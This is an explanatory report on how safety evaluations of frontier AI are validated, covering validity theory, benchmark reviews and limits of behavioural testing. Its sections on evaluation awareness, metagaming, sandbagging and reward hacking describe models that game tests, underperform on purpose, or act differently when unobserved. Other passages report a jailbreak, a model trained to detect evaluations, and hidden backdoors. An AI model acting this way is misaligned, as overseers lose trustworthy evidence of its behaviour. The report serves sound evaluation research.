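# How safety evaluations of frontier AI are validated

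## What it means to validate a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation of an AI system is a defined procedure that gives the system a set of tasks and scores the result, to support a stated claim about what the system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its protections hold. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) run such evaluations before release, as do government institutes and independent testers. Decisions depend on the scores. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, a document describing how the company plans to manage risk as its models improve. That year, several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

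Validating an evaluation means gathering evidence that its result supports the conclusions people draw from it. This work is separate from running the evaluation and is easy to skip, because the evaluation produces a score even if no one validates it.

A safety evaluation might test whether a coding agent respects explicit restrictions. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and edit code on its own. The tester gives it a program with a bug, asks for a repair, and adds two rules: do not open the folder of customer data, and do not connect to the internet. In some tasks, the quickest repair involves opening the forbidden folder. Afterwards, a script checks the log for breaches. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in four of 200 such tasks. The breach rate is 2%, and somebody now has to decide whether to let the agent work on real company code.

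### What goes into a score

The 2% describes a whole arrangement, of which the model is only one part.

| Part | In the restriction test | A change that could move the 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "This agent respects explicit restrictions" | Narrow it to restrictions on files, and the internet breaches drop out |
| Tasks | 200 repairs, some with a tempting shortcut | Add more shortcuts, or bury the rule in long instructions |
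| System | The model, its reasoning setting, its safeguards | Switch on a filter that blocks the folder |
| Harness | The prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the model acts | Use a memory that loses the rule halfway through a long job |
| Budget | Time, attempts, and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) | Allow longer runs, with more occasions for a breach |
| Scorer | A script that reads the log | Make the script catch indirect access too, such as copying the folder |

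In practice such changes can be large. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) collects several cases. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models on a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still climbing at 100 million, so even that score did not show the most the models could do. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving the relevant context as a run grows long. METR, an independent evaluator, first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given reliability) at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had obtained some of its successes through illegitimate shortcuts.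 Once METR stopped counting those, its estimate for the same model fell to about 6 hours.

OpenAI's own models are among those being tested, and it recommends its own agent software as a baseline, so its advice deserves some caution. But two of these three results come from outside evaluators, and they support the same conclusion.

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is based on the idea that validity depends on the claim as well as the measurement. The brief distinguishes a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract and can only be inferred. "The agent opened the folder in four of 200 tasks" is a claim about a criterion, while "The agent respects its operators' restrictions" is about a construct. The same log supports the second claim far more weakly, and a test that is sound for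 a narrow claim can be worthless for a broader one.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability tests measure what a system can do when the tester tries hard to bring it out. This effort is called elicitation, and capability tests typically go wrong because there is too little of it. A genuine success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure may only show that the tester used a poor harness or stopped early. Refusals can also hide a capability, since a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens scores as if it knew nothing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) mentions one remedy, which is to test "helpful-only" versions of a model, without the training that makes it refuse.

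The restriction test measures propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Pressing the agent harder to open the folder doesn't simply fix the test, because the result no longer shows what the agent does unpressed. A propensity test has to leave the choice open in a believable situation. It can go wrong because the situation is unlike real work, because the bad behaviour is rare and doesn't occur in the 200 tasks, or because the model behaves well only when it suspects a test. OpenAI explicitly leaves propensity out of its playbook, on the grounds that nobody yet understands well enough how harness choices affect such tests. This is a large omission, because many of the most serious worries about AI concern propensity.

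Safeguard tests examine the filters, monitors and blocking systems around a model. Their main weakness is that the test attacker may be less capable than a real one. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats the protections across many requests. They then built a custom harness that carried the pattern from turn to turn and kept it working after blocks. Had they only typed in clever prompts, their results could only have supported a claim about resistance to clever prompts. A test can also make a safeguard look worse than it is if the tester has a larger budget than any plausible attacker.

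In both capability and propensity tests, the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on how bad the model's behaviour can be. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues infer that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

### The terms of validation

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree under the same or comparable conditions. If the tester repeats the 200 tasks and gets 1%, then 3%, then 2%, the restriction test is fairly reliable. Results of 0% and then 9% would show that it is unreliable. A reliable test can still be consistently wrong, for example if its script never detects when the agent copies the whole folder.

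Construct validity is how far a score reflects the property the tester says it measures. For example, an agent may stay out of an off-limits folder only because it never worked out that the folder would help. Its score then reflects a lack of skill, not restraint, and a more capable successor with the same dispositions will look worse.

Predictive validity is how well a result forecasts what the system later does in use. A test can have one kind of validity without the other. For example, it might measure restraint perfectly in small, tidy programs but be a poor predictor of restraint during a month-long job in a messy one. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed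 close to those of the original models.

Sensitivity is the probability that a method detects a fault when the fault is present. It governs how much comfort a clean result should give. Suppose that before the test people see a 20% chance that an agent has a hidden disposition to ignore restrictions, and that the test wrongly flags 10% of sound agents. If sensitivity is 80%, the chance that an agent is faulty after a clean result is

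(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 5%.

With a sensitivity of 30%, the same calculation gives about 16%, which is hardly better than not testing. The tester sees the same clean result in both cases, so without an estimate of sensitivity nobody can tell how much evidence it provides.

A reference standard is an independently trusted answer for checking a method. Qualification is a body's formal acceptance of a method for a stated use. A regulator might qualify the restriction test for deciding whether an agent may work unattended on ordinary software, but decline to qualify it for hospital records.

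### Checking a new method against a trusted one

An alternative method is an evaluation method proposed to replace or supplement one already in use. Suppose a company wants an AI auditor to read an agent's transcripts in place of human reviewers. The usual way to validate the change is to collect cases with trusted answers, run the auditor on them without access to those answers, and count the breaches it misses and the false alarms it raises. The company should decide in advance how much agreement with the trusted answers is enough, and the cases should resemble those the auditor will later review. Toxicology regulators reason similarly when they consider replacements for animal tests.

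This works tolerably well for explicit restrictions, because a complete file log is enough to settle most disputes about whether the agent opened a folder. It works much less well for a question a safety team may care about more, which is whether the agent would hide a breach if it believed nobody could find out. Logs can't settle that, so the company may use human judgement as its reference standard instead. Suppose 20 of 100 transcripts contain a concealed breach, and human reviewers find 14 of them. A perfect AI auditor finds all 20, but six of them are counted as false alarms because the reviewers missed them. A poor auditor that finds only the same 14 gets a perfect score. Measuring agreement with an imperfect standard therefore favours methods that make the same mistakes, and it can't by itself show that a new method is better than the old one.

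Developers sometimes judge a new model's safety by comparing it with a model they have already assessed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this "relative capability assessment" in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of its member developers' practices. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model its developer already judged safe enough to release, the developer infers that the new model also poses acceptable risk. This inference takes little effort and is often reasonable, but it repeats any mistake in the earlier judgement and depends on the benchmarks tracking the dangerous skill. The Forum notes that two models can perform alike on general tests even when one of them has improved in a narrow field that matters for risk.

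Researchers can partly make up for the missing standard. They can plant a known fault in a model and see whether a method finds it, or compare test results with how the model behaves in real use. But a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, and evidence from real use comes only after the decision to release the model.

### Two assumptions that frontier models can break

People who test manufactured things can usually assume that the object does not react to the test. A steel beam, for example, carries a load in the laboratory as it would in a bridge. Examiners of people have never been able to assume this, and evaluators of frontier models are increasingly unable to.

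Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. In the restriction test, for example, the agent might write in its reasoning that the customer folder looks like bait. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls evaluation awareness a standing confounder for behavioural tests of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend. A model may behave well in the test because of its dispositions or because it guesses that it is being tested, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone.

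Metagaming is a broader concept, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) define in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story, whether in training, testing or use. An agent that avoids the folder because a monitor might record the access is metagaming, even if it never considers whether the job is real. Such an agent could pass every test and still misbehave in use whenever it believed, rightly or wrongly, that no monitor was running.

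Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on a test, for example when a model answers badly because it has read that a high score will block its deployment.

A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score through a shortcut the evaluator did not intend, such as editing the checks meant to judge its repair. In a background page on models that cheat in evaluations, the US standards agency NIST (2025) argues that the validity of a measurement depends on what the evaluator intended. Whether the model understood that it was cheating is a separate question.

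Contamination means that test tasks or answers are in a model's training data or available to it during the test. NIST reports that the testing company Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance dropped by about 15%.

Reward hacking and contamination can occur without the model suspecting a test. The other three involve how the model understands its situation, and the evidence for them is hard to interpret. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that researchers could rarely say with confidence that a model acted as it did because it recognised a test, even when it had reasoned about the evaluation at length. If a model writes that it suspects a test, a good result becomes weaker evidence, but the suspicion doesn't prove the result false.

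The other assumption is that results for one version carry over to the next. A manufacturer who crash-tests one car learns about every car of the same design, but AI developers keep training a model, change its harness and release a successor within months. Rates of misaligned actions can rise or fall between versions of the same model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late stage of the capability training of OpenAI's o3 with the version that OpenAI released. The rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, and rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in a test that gives the model a reason to underperform.

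Evidence about a method can become outdated in the same way. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may catch metagaming in one version and miss it in the next if the later version stops writing such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming declined along with the misconduct in the log test, but they could not yet tell whether o3 was behaving well for good reasons or had learned not to write the reasoning down.

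### How large the problem is

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues, February 2026), which covers evidence published before December 2025, concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The report also describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform on tests and how they behave in real use, and it gives three causes. Some benchmarks don't measure the skill they are named for, since a multiple-choice format lets a model find the answer by elimination or some other shortcut. Scores are poor predictors of behaviour in use. Models also fail in ways that no tester foresaw, as when researchers got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The report makes more limited claims about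 models undermining oversight. They did so in particular laboratory settings, where they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) calls behaviour that undermines control a major challenge to safety testing in practice. It came out of a May meeting with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already confounded some evaluations, and cites Apollo Research, an outside tester, which concluded that its tests of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The paper also says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

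These judgements come from expert panels that are not independent of each other. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the Singapore steering committee, and the Singapore report draws on the earlier one. The Singapore report considers it unclear how reliably future systems will be able to recognise a well-designed evaluation, so it does not claim that the difficulty must get worse.

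## The argument from a test score to a safety claim

A decision to release a model based on a test score relies on an argument that usually nobody writes down. For example, a tester might find that a model answered 12% of a set of hacking questions correctly, but the company needs to support a claim such as "this model will not help a novice attack a network". Measurement theorists try to spell out the steps from the score to the claim so that other people can check them.

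In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl took up this problem for tests of qualities, such as intelligence, that nobody can observe directly. They thought it naive to ask whether a test is valid. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes their reason: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Cronbach and Meehl proposed drawing up a nomological network, a map of how the hidden quality relates to other qualities and to things people can observe. A network for intelligence might link it to memory and verbal skill, link each of those to particular tasks, and predict which scores should rise together. If the predictions fail, either the test or the theory of the quality is flawed. Salaudeen and colleagues say AI evaluation lacks an explicit network of this kind, and they do not supply one. This matters for safety because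 qualities like "respects restrictions" arguably have even less theory behind them than intelligence does.

### From the claim to the evidence

Salaudeen and colleagues turn this tradition into a procedure. An evaluator first names the object of the claim and decides whether it is a directly measurable criterion or an abstract construct, as in the Stanford brief. The evaluator then states the claim in full and asks how far it extends beyond what the test measured, because a claim that extends further needs more evidence.

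That evidence concerns five types of validity. Content validity is whether the test covers the relevant cases. Criterion validity, which includes predictive validity, is whether the score tracks a trusted standard or a later outcome. Construct validity has the meaning already given. External validity is whether the result holds in other settings. Consequential validity refers to the real-world effects of using the test.

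Content and external validity always need attention. Which other kinds of validity matter depends on how the measurement relates to the claim. The table applies the framework's rules to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Relation of measurement to claim | Example, starting from a high GPQA score | What the evaluator must show |
|---|---|---|
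| The claim is about the thing measured | The model answers multiple-choice science questions at this level | Content and external validity |
| The claim is about a different measurable thing | The model will do well in a doctoral qualifying exam | Criterion validity too |
| The same, but nobody can check the link directly | The model will diagnose patients well, because it reasons well about science | Construct validity of the step in between |
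| The claim is about an abstract quality | The model can reason in general | Construct validity in all its parts |

Many psychometricians treat every kind of validity as part of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues instead side with Lissitz and Samuelsen (2007), who argued that a test can be valid for a practical use if it reliably predicts the outcome, even while experts disagree about what it measures. This position is attractive for safety work, where definitions are contested and decisions are urgent. But a test that predicted outcomes for past models may fail to do so for the next one, and without a theory of why it worked, nobody will anticipate the failure.

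Wallach and colleagues (2025) start from the concept being measured and work towards the score, using a scheme adapted from political science. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises its four levels. The background concept is the loose set of meanings people attach to a phrase such as "helping with a cyberattack". The systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen for a purpose, perhaps "raises the chance that a person without security training gains control of a small company's network within a week". The measurement instrument is the question set with its scoring rules, and the measurement is the resulting score, here the 12%.

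Separating the levels helps people see what they disagree about. If one reviewer thinks that explaining a published attack tool counts as help and another doesn't, they disagree about the definition, and adding test questions won't settle it. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to decide on the definition before they build the instrument. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow them to start with an existing score and ask which claims it supports, since the people who publish a score often aren't the ones who rely on it.

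### One claim, facet by facet

The steps from Salaudeen and colleagues also apply to the claim about novices, although their paper does not discuss cyberattacks. Suppose the only evidence for this claim is the 12% score on 500 short-answer questions about network security.

A tester could measure most of what the claim describes by giving practice networks to people without security training, letting half of them use the model, and comparing how many in each group break in. The claim is therefore about a criterion, though a different one from how accurately the model answers questions.

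The content validity of short questions is doubtful. An attacker has to find a target, get in, move between machines and fix whatever goes wrong on the way. Short questions mostly test recall of facts about these stages and leave out the patient troubleshooting that a beginner needs most. Security experts could match the questions to the stages of real attacks and write new tasks for the parts that no question covers.

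The argument fails on criterion validity, because nobody has shown that models with low scores on this set give novices no help. A model might know little about the obscure protocols in the questions and still guide a beginner through a ready-made tool. Testers could fill this gap by repeating the trial with novices for several models with low and high scores, to see whether score and help rise together. They can't see this if they include only low-scoring models, a problem that psychometricians call restricted range. The trial also has to be large, because with 100 people in each group, testers would usually miss a rise in successful attacks from 5% to 10%.

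A company might try to avoid the trial by arguing that the low score shows low hacking ability, and that a model with low hacking ability can't help a beginner. This argument treats hacking ability as a construct, so it needs construct validity, which has three parts. Structural validity requires the questions to group into the sub-skills that the theory of hacking ability predicts. Convergent validity requires the scores to agree with other measures of the same ability, such as results on a cyber range. Discriminant validity requires the score to separate low ability from everything else that lowers a score, including refusals, misread instructions and deliberate underperformance. The 12% doesn't yet meet this last requirement, because refusals alone could produce it. Testers could look for these other causes by running a helpful-only version of the model and reading its wrong answers. Even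 then, the company would still have to show that a model with low hacking ability can't help a beginner, since carrying out an attack and coaching someone through one are different skills.

Failures of external validity are harder to notice. The company asked each question once, in English, without tools. A real novice can rephrase a request for days, paste in error messages and connect the model to scanning software, so the testers would need to repeat the test under those conditions.

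Consequential validity matters once people use the score to make a decision. If a score below 20% permits release, developers have a reason to push the score down, for instance by training the model to refuse questions phrased in this style. The score would then fall even though the model still gives the same help when questions are phrased differently. A second, secret set of questions would expose this. Salaudeen and colleagues see a similar danger in regulation. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and a benchmark that misses the real risk would give regulators a false sense of security.

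The score does support the smaller claim that, under these conditions, the model answers few questions of this kind correctly. Salaudeen and colleagues consider it a strength of their approach that an imperfect measurement can still support some claim. But the smaller claim is little help to someone deciding whether to release the model. The framework also sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of the GPQA claims as subjective.

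### The proxy of a proxy

The hacking example uses ability as a proxy for help, and answers as a proxy for ability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found this "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure to be typical. Designers choose a set of prompts or scenarios to represent safety, then reduce the model's conduct in them to a number, such as the share of prompts it refuses. Each step needs its own justification. For example, a developer who halves a model's toxicity score may not have halved the harm to users, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

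The substitutes also tend to become worse measures of what they stand for when developers use them to select or train models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper compares gamed benchmarks with gamed training rewards but does not claim that both have the same cause.

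Yu and colleagues make four recommendations on measurement. Designers should define each harm separately and state whose judgement of harm they are using. They should record the exact model version, settings, prompts and automated judge. They should draw test material from real conversations, or check synthetic material against them. They should keep revising the benchmark with the people the harm affects. Recording versions makes a result repeatable but doesn't make it a better measure of real harm, so improvements in validity have to come mostly from the other three recommendations.

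Their simplest illustration multiplies a model's failure rate by how often the request occurs in practice. In published benchmark results, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hateful ones, which look like similar results. In a collection of real chats, self-harm requests made up about 5 in 10,000 queries and hateful ones 14 in 10,000. The estimated rates at which users get an answer are then

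self-harm: (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 ≈ 1 in 100,000 queries

hate: (1 − 0.951) × 0.0014 ≈ 7 in 100,000 queries.

This improves on the bare refusal rate, but it assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts, which is again a matter of external validity.

A larger illustration covers American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the benchmark's "good" threshold in 12.5% of cases. Yu and colleagues nonetheless estimate about 14 times as much potential harm for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they assume that OpenAI has 59% of use and Anthropic 3%. They offer the figures only as illustrations, and their automated scorer agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of just 30 sampled items. Still, the calculation shows that a claim about harm depends on facts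 about users that no test of the model can provide.

### A fault that the tests never reach

The defects described so far can be repaired with better questions, a trial, or more realistic conditions. For one sort of fault, though, more testing of the same kind may not help at all. A model might behave well whenever it detects some sign of a test and misbehave when the sign is missing. If every test contains the sign, the model will pass them all.

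*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes two simulated agents that fail at almost the same rate in testing but at very different rates in use. Each agent crosses a grid containing deadly lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, but in use they appear only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere. The other takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the two agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

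The theorem behind the example rests on three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- Models can make their behaviour depend on information that correlates with being tested.
- Among the possible models there are two that behave identically in all the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

Both models therefore produce the same distribution of test results, so no rule for reading the results can tell them apart better than chance. The proof is short because the third assumption nearly contains the conclusion. The reasoning also applies to objects that don't react to tests. For example, load tests alone can't rule out that a bridge will hold on every day of testing and collapse the day after. Engineers don't worry about this possibility because physics gives them independent grounds to rule it out. The dispute about AI is over whether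 anyone has comparable grounds to rule out the two-faced model.

Santos-Grueiro also built a small language model of this kind by training Llama-3.2-3B to output one label after a preamble announcing an evaluation and another after a preamble announcing real use. It output the correct label every time on new prompts. With reworded preambles, it was correct in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and produced the "real use" label once. Such models therefore exist, but this one had learned a particular wording and could not detect testing in general.

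The best formal statement is probably the one by Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, because it puts a size on the problem. Let a trigger be any input that sets off the bad behaviour. Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of inputs in real use. L is the difference in average harm between triggered and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator draws m test inputs at random and sees only the outputs. On inputs without a trigger, the faulty model's outputs match a safe model's exactly, and on triggers they differ completely (Srivastava later relaxes this second condition). Then for any method of estimating the harm in real use, the average error in the worse of the two cases, safe or faulty, is at least

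(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

In the 200-task restriction test from the previous section, if one task in 1,000 contains a trigger, the chance that none turns up is 0.999^200, or about 82%. If one real job in five contains a trigger and L is 1, the true rates of harm are 0% for the safe agent and 20% for the faulty one, and the formula gives a minimum error of 0.05 × 0.82, or about 4 percentage points. The tester needs about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of meeting at least one trigger. If the test tasks never contain the trigger, ε is zero and the minimum error stays at δL / 4 however many tasks the tester adds.

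A tester who searches for triggers should do better than one who samples at random. Srivastava also has a result for testers who search, which is much less alarming than it first looks. It covers triggers scattered at random over all possible inputs, so no search strategy improves the odds of finding one. Such triggers are as rare in use as in testing, and with the numbers above, the minimum error falls to about 0.0002.

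Making a trigger that is common in use but practically impossible to find requires cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives such a construction for classifiers. The saboteur hides a check for a digital signature inside the model, and no efficient tester who can only query the model can distinguish the altered version from the original. Srivastava's variant gives the secret key to whoever controls the inputs in real use. Both constructions need a deliberate saboteur, and Srivastava states that such worst-case results do not imply that ordinary trained models hide triggers.

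A test that misses hidden faults can still be useful. Suppose that before a test, people give a model an 80% chance of being sound, a 15% chance of being openly faulty and a 5% chance of being faulty only when it isn't being tested. The model then passes a test that catches every open fault but no hidden ones. The chance of any fault drops from 20% to 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6%. Repeating the test won't reduce the remaining risk, which comes entirely from hidden faults, so other evidence is needed.

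### Evidence from outside the test

One way to reduce the hidden share is to make tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro proves that a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use only as far as the information available to it differs. If the best possible guesser, shown an equal mix of test and real inputs, is right 55% of the time, the rate of any given behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two. This gives a theoretical reason to build tests from real conversations. But a 10-point limit is loose for catastrophic behaviour, because a model could do something disastrous in no tests and in 1% of real cases and still be well within it.

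Access to the model's internals offers a different kind of evidence. Srivastava considers a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags the triggered state. Let its sensitivity be 90% and let it wrongly flag 5% of ordinary inputs. If it flags 22% of real inputs, the true share of triggers is

(0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 20%.

The number of inputs this calculation requires depends on the quality of the probe and the precision wanted, and no longer on how rare triggers are in the test. But the calculation also requires a sample of real inputs and a probe with known error rates. To measure the probe's sensitivity, the tester needs examples of the triggered state, and the lack of such examples was the original problem.

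Some detectors try to avoid this circle. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that looks for hidden conditional behaviour without being told the trigger or the behaviour. However, in that paper's tests, a few of the 518 groups of prompts lay close to a trigger by design. The problem was worst for reward hacking, where the detector may have picked up only that training had concentrated on that kind of task. More generally, according to Santos-Grueiro, nobody yet knows how to show that an internal feature corresponds to robustly good behaviour rather than to a habit specific to the test.

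Training records may help developers find faults that no saboteur planted. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) points out that when a model becomes deceptive through ordinary training, no attacker has chosen its trigger at random. The trigger must come from the model's architecture and training data, and developers have both. The paper compares this to its own construction for hiding a backdoor, which anyone with the key used to build it can easily expose. It claims only that training access may be enough to find the trigger, and it calls for research on whether the search is feasible in practice.

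The remaining reply is about what the model can do. The minimum error in Srivastava's formula is proportional to L, the extra harm that a triggered model causes. If the model can't do serious harm even when it tries, L is small and a hidden disposition matters little. The model must also be able to notice the cue and act on it reliably, and the results with reworded preambles suggest that Santos-Grueiro's small model couldn't. This reply works better for the claim about novices than for a claim about good character. A company could train a copy of the model to assist beginners, give it good tools, and see whether beginners break into more networks with its help. If they don't, the company no longer has to guess how the model would behave unobserved, but it must show that the training and tools brought out everything the model could do.

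## Reviews and audits of existing benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people can find many of its faults by reading it, without running a model. Reviewers read the papers that introduce benchmarks and count how many follow good practice. Auditors go through the tasks and check whether the scoring is right.

### What 29 reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened these for relevance, leaving 522, which 29 expert reviewers cut to 445. GPT-4o mini may have excluded some relevant papers, since its F1 score, which penalises both misses and wrong inclusions, was 84% on 50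 articles that people had also labelled.

For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon it is supposed to measure, the task, the scoring metric and the claims its designers made. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks, of targets such as "harmlessness", were often contested. Including the papers that gave no definition, nearly six in ten benchmarks lacked an agreed definition of what they measured. A contested definition is still better than none, because readers can see whether it covers their own case.

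Designers often used tasks that were easy to get, which statisticians call convenience sampling. This was the only source of tasks in 12.3% of benchmarks and one of several in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it would cope with larger ones.

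Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are rough. Two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also gives inconsistent figures. It reports that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks, but later that 38.2% reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, a group that can't be smaller than the first. Still, the conclusion about statistics would hold unless the 16% figure were badly wrong.

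The review's choice of papers is a larger limitation for safety. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, although these tests often feature in release decisions.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts.

| Recommendation | What a designer should do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a working definition, say what it leaves out, and measure any sub-skills separately |
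| Measure only the phenomenon | Test skills such as following a format on their own, so that they don't distort the score |
| Choose representative tasks | Sample from the whole range of possible tasks, and reword some to see whether wording matters |
| Acknowledge reused data | Report the strengths and faults of the older test, and compare scores on the two |
| Prepare for contamination | Look for the tasks in training data, and keep some tasks secret |
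| Use statistics | Justify the number of tasks and report the uncertainty of each main score |
| Analyse errors | Read the failures and check whether they reflect the phenomenon or something else |
| Justify construct validity | Explain each step from the definition to the tasks, the score and the claim |

### Benchmarks built for safety

Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks, the source of the "proxy-of-a-proxy" criticism in the previous section, covers more of the tests relevant to this report. In 143 of the benchmarks (68%), the model receives one isolated message and gives one reply. This format cannot include multi-turn attacks such as the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, or show a coding agent forgetting a restriction halfway through a long job.

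Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only for risks that their designers already understood, using triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of a known risk, for example by automatically altering prompts until one succeeds. Yu and colleagues count only two that could reveal a wholly unforeseen behaviour, which they consider a serious gap. Arguably, open-ended exploration is better left to human testers than to a fixed set of questions, but this is reasonable only if someone does the exploring and readers know what the benchmark omits. Only 72 of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

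The scoring is often crude as well. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of pass-or-fail outcomes, which gives the same weight to a mild insult and to usable instructions for a poison. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those have a scale justified by a source such as prior research or an industry standard. Almost all (94%) include some acknowledgment of uncertainty, but it is usually a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the measured failure rate as a lower bound on the rate in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do, but they do not say how large the margin should be.

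The AIR 2024 benchmark takes its list of risks from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and its automated judge agrees closely with human raters. But it reports refusal rates, such as 89%, without a margin of error, and it tests models only on single messages.

### Why weak benchmarks stay in use

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and gives nine reasons for caution. Three concern the tests themselves, which may have poor documentation, weak construct validity or narrow coverage. The other six concern neglected social context, commercial pressure, gaming, how benchmarks become standard, how quickly models outgrow them, and unforeseen failures.

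Eriksson and colleagues describe incentives that help to explain why known faults persist. Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors, so they have little reason to look for weaknesses in a test on which they do well. A benchmark can also become standard because it appeared alongside a popular model, whether or not it suits what people later use it for. Eriksson and colleagues also cite Ren and others, who found that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one.

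Outsiders often lack the material to check a published score. In one analysis that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating the results. In another, only nine of 30 models had a published report of how much their training data overlapped with the test data.

Eriksson and colleagues found publications by following citations to and from well-cited critiques, rather than by searching a database, and kept only those whose main subject was a problem with benchmarks. Their review can therefore show what kinds of problem exist, but not how common they are. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) concludes that policymakers should help assess which benchmarks deserve trust, according to conditions such as clear documentation and regular updating.

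### Checking the tasks one by one

Reviewers of papers rarely discover that a benchmark's official answer is wrong, because someone has to solve the task or grade the answers again to find such an error.

In SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, a model is given a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects and must fix the code. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Less than two years later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious faults in many of the 500.

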